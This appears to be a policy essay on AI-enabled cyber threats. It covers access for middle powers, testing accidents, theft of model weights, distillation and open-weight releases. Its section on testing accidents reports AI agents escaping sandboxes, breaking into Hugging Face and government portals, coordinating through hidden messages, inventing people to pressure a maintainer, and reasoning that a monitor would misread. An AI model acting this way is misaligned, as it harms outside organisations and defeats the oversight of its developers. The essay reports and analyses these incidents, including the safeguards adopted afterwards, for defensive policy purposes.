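Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) divides the options for "middle powers" into alignment and coordination. A country that aligns itself with the United States or China offers data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access. It may get good terms in normal times, but the bargain doesn't guarantee access to the newest model in a crisis. Chatham House prefers coordination, in which countries share information and negotiate as a group.

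**Testing agreements.** Other governments could offer developers their expertise, as Britain does. A written agreement with both the developer and the US government would be more reliable than Britain's voluntary arrangement, because it could specify when the US government may delay a test and for how long. But few countries have much expertise to offer. The British institute needed five months to build its hardest test network, and a developer gains little from additional laboratories that repeat the same work.

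**Shared access among allies.** A group of allies could run one model at a secure site and use it to search for flaws in software that any of them use. Chatham House thinks such a bloc could bargain with AI companies, because the companies want customers' trust and a stable market. But each new member would also give spies another place from which to steal the model or its findings. If each country had an independent 2% chance of a theft each year, a group of ten would have an 18% chance of at least one, and a group of thirty would have a 45% chance. Sharing only confirmed flaws and fixes with members would keep the model safer.

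Allies would also need a rule about keeping software flaws secret. The US process for deciding whether to disclose flaws exempts those that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding, so a flaw that Japan passed to the NSA for defense could stay secret without a review. The allies could avoid this by agreeing to tell the software's maker at the same time as they tell one another.

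**Domestic models.** No foreign government can switch off a model that a country trains and runs itself. South Korea has made some progress towards having one. SK Telecom built a 519-billion-parameter model for the state's sovereign AI project, and it passed the first evaluation in early 2026, before the export order (SK Telecom's *[Inside T] Omnimodal Foundation Model Team on Advancing to Phase 2*). But a model's size doesn't establish its hacking skill, and Chatham House considers the next Mythos-scale advance unlikely to come from outside the United States or China. A national model that only matches the best free ones adds little to security, except for a government that doesn't trust how others trained theirs. Japan's whole November package costs less than the $100 million in credits Anthropic started Glasswing with, so it could not pay for a serious attempt at a frontier model.

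A government can download an open-weight model today, run it on its own computers and keep its searches private. Such models are a better substitute in defence than in attack. In the *CyberBinGym* tests, the open-weight Kimi K3 recovered most of the flaws but exploited none, and a defender can often repair a flaw without a working exploit. However, criminals can download the same model on the same day, so the government gets no head start. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and some governments will not accept these on sensitive networks, even on machines with no internet connection.

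**Crisis channels.** Chatham House suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for private contacts between states, and argues that past crises showed that states need contacts with companies too. South Korea's scramble for facts in June shows how such a channel could help. A channel would not have restored access, because Anthropic had to obey the order. But a government could use one to agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model that stays available and a list of the repairs in progress. This is the cheapest of the five options and helps with all the others, but it leaves the dependence in place.

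For countries like Japan and South Korea, the most practical approach is probably to have access to American models from at least two companies, plus an open-weight model ready to run on local machines. Having a second company protects a country if the first refuses or if an order targets the first company's models, as in June. If Washington restricted every American developer, only the local model would still work.

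### Countries with neither models nor leverage

Most countries have no laboratory to offer, no chip industry and no finance minister whom the US Treasury needs. The members Anthropic added to Glasswing in June came from just over 15 countries, while 193 countries belong to the United Nations. Anthropic said it intended to extend the programme's geographical reach much further. Chatham House warns that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity.

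Richer countries have a selfish reason to help poorer ones defend themselves. In *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*, Komaitis (2026) argues that countries without advanced defences will become easier targets and that the damage will spread to other countries. Attackers have already used poorly secured devices in one country to disrupt hospitals and pipelines in others. The NotPetya malware started in Ukraine but did much of its damage far away.

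Giving every government a restricted model would be risky, because some would use it against dissidents or neighbours and others could not protect it from thieves. Anthropic's rules already allow it to reject applicants because of the legal environment they operate in. Such a rule may be sensible, but it also shuts out hospitals in badly governed countries, whose patients have no influence over how their government behaves.

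A service that searches these countries' software for flaws would avoid much of that risk. A trusted team could scan a ministry's payment system and send back the flaws with suggested repairs, without sharing the model. At current prices, a scan like the one described for the waterworks would cost about $480 in model fees, so the larger expense would be paying people to check the results and install the fixes. Dishonest officials could still misuse the findings if the same software ran elsewhere, which is a reason to limit the service to code that only the country uses and to report flaws in any other software to its maker.

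No institution has clear responsibility for such a service. Chatham House describes a network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include Kenya as well as Britain, the EU and Japan, but the network has no mandate for political action. Komaitis notes that a United Nations working group on digital security repeatedly failed to agree on substantive final reports. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation, may be a more useful starting point for banks, since Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief it on Mythos. A central bank without access could at least learn from a briefing which systems to check first.

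## How the capability escapes its holders

Access agreements like Japan's are less useful if attackers can get the same capability without one. The capability can escape in four main ways. A developer's own models can attack outsiders by accident, a thief can copy a model, a rival can train its own model on the original's answers, and another developer can build an equivalent and perhaps publish it. Checking who opens an account makes it harder to collect a model's answers but does little to prevent the other three.

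### Accidents during testing

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by switching off its safeguards and telling it to attack practice targets. The test should take place in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from real systems. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real companies and people.

The most serious known case was in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test called ExploitGym in a sandbox that could reach only an internal store of software packages. OpenAI (2026) reports that they found a zero-day in the store's software and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and broke in to get them, though nobody had told them to attack the company.

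The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents had found a way out of the sandbox and hundreds took part in the attack. OpenAI had missed several warnings (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

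| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another in the package store, and later reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Set off a security alarm | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took the store offline, tightened the rules and resumed testing on 7 July |
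| 8–9 July | Got out again through another flaw | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | | Detected suspicious activity, contained it and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had by then stopped the attack itself and announced it publicly, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. In June, an agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Agents also leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

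OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, found among 141,006 test runs. In each case Claude's prompt stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered. An unreleased research model broke into the third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

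At first Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. The earliest of these break-ins dated from April. The office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

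In July Anthropic blamed the test setup more than the models, but it later changed its mind. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw (Anthropic, 2026). Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the real incident, because it would have concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated.

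AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The runs were not fully independent, since some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

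### New rules for testers

Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out:

- Keep the sandbox off the internet by default, and verify this before each test.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test starts.
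- Confirm that the task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for a way round it.
- Give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment, and state which targets are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and redesigning its tests (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, also recommends short-lived passwords and rehearsed emergency shutdowns, and warns testers not to rely on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

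OpenAI put two independent layers of network isolation around risky work. When its monitors flag a serious problem, staff must pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

These rules would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, where the connection was open. They are less reliable against a model that can find a new way out. On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced its improvements, another OpenAI agent got round the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months. It resumed in October with environments that work offline, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains.

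Government review before release would not have helped much either. The US framework was finished weeks after the breach (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), and its timetable depends on when a developer plans to share a model with outsiders. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To prevent such accidents, a rule would have to apply from when a developer starts training or testing a dangerous model.

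### Theft of the weights

A company can cut off a customer by closing their account because the model's weights never left the company's computers. A thief who copies the weights needs no account and can run the model on rented or stolen hardware, train it to stop refusing requests, and pass it on. The developer can't see the thief's requests, and neither the developer nor a government can switch the copy off. The stolen model becomes dated because the thief doesn't get the next version, but it can still exploit old flaws, which stay unpatched on many machines for years.

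The files for SK Telecom's 519-billion-parameter model would take up about 519 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy them over a network in under an hour and a half. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying would take six days, giving security staff much more time to notice. This is why limits on outgoing traffic are among the more useful protections, and why developers also try to keep fewer copies.

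*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, is the standard reference on weight theft. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to attacking the supply chain, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
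| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

A developer starts by gathering all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people who can reach them, and hardening the software through which everyone else uses the model. It also needs a programme against insider threats and its own testers regularly attacking its defences. The highest level of security requires physical limits on how much data can leave, completely isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that lets people use the weights but not copy them. RAND expected developers to need help from the national security agencies to reach that level.

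Developers have committed to security well below SL5. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard called ASL-3, designed to stop criminal groups and most insiders but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended roughly SL2 for a model that gives substantial help with serious cyberattacks. SL2 would be weak protection for a model as capable as Mythos, which a foreign intelligence service would want.

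In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. RAND recommends measures like these, but Anthropic describes them without saying which RAND security level it meets, so outsiders can't tell which attackers it now expects to stop. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic concedes that it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its protection against theft.

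The clearest public example of weights escaping is the leak of LLaMA, then Meta's language model, which involved no break-in. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them on the internet forum 4chan, as Vincent (2023) describes in *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it could not recover those that people had already downloaded. Vetting failed because every approved researcher held a complete copy. Anthropic's partners, by contrast, use Mythos on computers that Anthropic or its cloud providers control, so a dishonest partner can misuse the model but can't simply post it online.

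No comparable leak of a restricted hacking model is publicly known. This is only mildly reassuring, because a state that stole one would keep quiet, as the NSA did about its own hacking tools until somebody stole EternalBlue. During the accidents at OpenAI, the company's agents took administrator control of a service inside its research network and held it for about a week. Foreign hackers trying to steal a model could use a similar one to look for the same kind of weakness.

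### Distillation

A rival with an ordinary account can obtain part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers it receives. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using the method to build competitors.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The companies reached it through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

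The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which is normal for a busy programmer, so Anthropic can't find them just by counting requests. It looks for groups of accounts that share payment details, send similar prompts at coordinated times, or repeatedly ask for the kind of step-by-step answer that is useful for training. It then closes the accounts, tells other AI companies and cloud providers what to look for, and asks for stronger proof of identity on the kinds of account fraudsters often use. A customer testing Claude on thousands of similar documents can look much like a distiller, so stricter detection will also block some honest businesses.

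Bans make distillation harder, but a banned distiller keeps the answers it has already collected. Safeguards against hacking may do more to protect the hacking capability. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic diverted high-risk security requests to a weaker model, so a distiller with a public account would have collected few of the stronger model's exploits. But the distiller could still copy the stronger model's general skill at programming and at working through long tasks, and programming skill is much of what hacking requires.

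On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Naming the companies may make cloud providers and resellers more careful, but an advisory has no legal force of its own, and distillation is not in itself illegal. In talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

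People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the official's supports tighter controls and the other makes the Chinese developers look better.

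Anthropic's figures fit the more modest view somewhat better. DeepSeek had about one eighty-seventh as many exchanges as MiniMax, a gap that the two companies' reputations don't reflect. DeepSeek has also published training methods that developers elsewhere adopted, which it can't have obtained by copying answers. The comparison is weak evidence, because Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected on its own models, and a few well-chosen questions may be more useful for training than millions of ordinary ones. A better test would be whether Chinese progress slows after American companies cut off most of the traffic, but nobody knows how much they fail to detect.

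Even a modest contribution from distillation matters for security policy if the resulting model is open-weight. A Chinese company that distils an American model and publishes the weights gives the copied ability to everyone, including criminals who could never have run thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy it themselves.

### Independent development and open release

A developer can also reach the same capability independently. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's lead over its closest American competitor was short.

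The *CyberBinGym* experiment gave open-weight and closed models the same 100 vulnerabilities. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 recovered nearly three-quarters as many as GPT-5.6, the best closed model tested, but exploited none. Kimi might still be able to write an exploit occasionally, since a model with a true success rate of 3% on such tasks would have about a 5% chance of failing all 100. Each model also used its own company's agent software, which may explain part of the difference.

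Still, the results suggest that open-weight models are much closer to closed ones at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic's tests after the June export order, in which an older Kimi model matched Fable 5, add little evidence because the tasks were simple.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best models depend on what people compare. Epoch AI calculated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months, using a combined score from many general tests. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Ee and Kraprayoon estimated the open-weight gap at about eight months. Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos within six to 12 months.

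A reasonable estimate of the diffusion lag is therefore about eight months, with a plausible range from three months to a little over a year. This range matters because, in the earlier head-start calculation, a three-month lag leaves 36% of machines exposed and a 12-month lag leaves 2%. Mythos Preview has been public knowledge for eight months, so an open-weight equivalent is due about now if the central estimate is right. However, Kimi K3 failed to complete any exploits, which suggests that the lag may be longer for whole attacks than for finding flaws.

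General tests could mislead in either direction. Developers may train their models to do well on well-known tests, which makes an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is. But attackers can improve an open-weight model after release by training it on hacking tasks or giving it better tools, and published scores usually don't reflect these improvements. The starting date is also uncertain, because a developer has a model for weeks or months before announcing it.

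Some attackers can build or steal a model instead of waiting for an open release. Suppose a hostile state could expect to get an open-weight equivalent after eight months on average, build its own after 12, or steal one after 60. If these were independent events with constant rates, it would have the capability by one route or another after an average of 4.4 months. Perfect protection against theft would lengthen this only to 4.8 months, while stopping open releases would lengthen it to 10. The figures are invented, and the routes are not really independent because distillation speeds up both development and open releases, but the example illustrates why closing a single route may delay an attacker less than it seems to. A small criminal gang that can't build or steal a model depends almost entirely on open releases and access to other people's accounts.

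### Whether to restrict open releases

Supporters of restriction stress that a release is permanent and helps unskilled attackers most, because they had no substitute before. The testing accidents are another reason for restriction. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders although nobody had asked it to, and monitoring could have stopped it because a company controlled the computers. With an open-weight model of similar ability, a careless user could cause the same kind of accident on a machine that nobody else can monitor or shut down. Many people would give such an agent internet access because that makes it more useful.

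Defenders also have a good case for broad access, and Hugging Face's experience supports it. When its staff found an unknown AI agent in their systems, they used open-source models on their own infrastructure to contain the attack and reconstruct what had happened. They did not have to send their logs to an outside company or ask its permission to examine malicious code. Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the incident, called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the breach. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", which would also benefit his company commercially because it hosts open models.

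An open-weight model keeps working after an export order, though a small waterworks would still lack the staff to use it. Open weights most benefit defenders who have technical skill but no special standing, such as independent researchers, security firms in smaller countries and companies whose applications for access a developer has refused.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which defenders have an advantage that may not last. It calls for governments to require model developers, and the companies that host models, to secure the systems they control. These requirements could cover a company that runs an open-weight model for customers, but they would not cover someone who runs it at home.

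American restrictions alone would also have a limited effect, because a ban on American releases would leave attackers with the Chinese models and push some defenders towards them. An agreement that included the main Chinese developers would achieve much more. China has reason to want one, because criminals can use its companies' models against Chinese hospitals too.

Drawing a line between finding flaws and exploiting them is more practical than a general ban. A model like Kimi K3, which finds many flaws but seldom or never completes an exploit, gives defenders most of what they need, and there is a strong case for letting them have it. The case is weaker for an open-weight model that can reliably break into well-defended systems without help. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should therefore test it as an attacker would use it, with its refusals trained away, extra training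 on hacking, and good tools. If the model crosses the line, the developer could keep the weights private and offer access through accounts while software makers use the model to repair their products. The delay would have to be long enough for customers to install the patches, and it would lose much of its value as soon as a competitor published an equivalent model.
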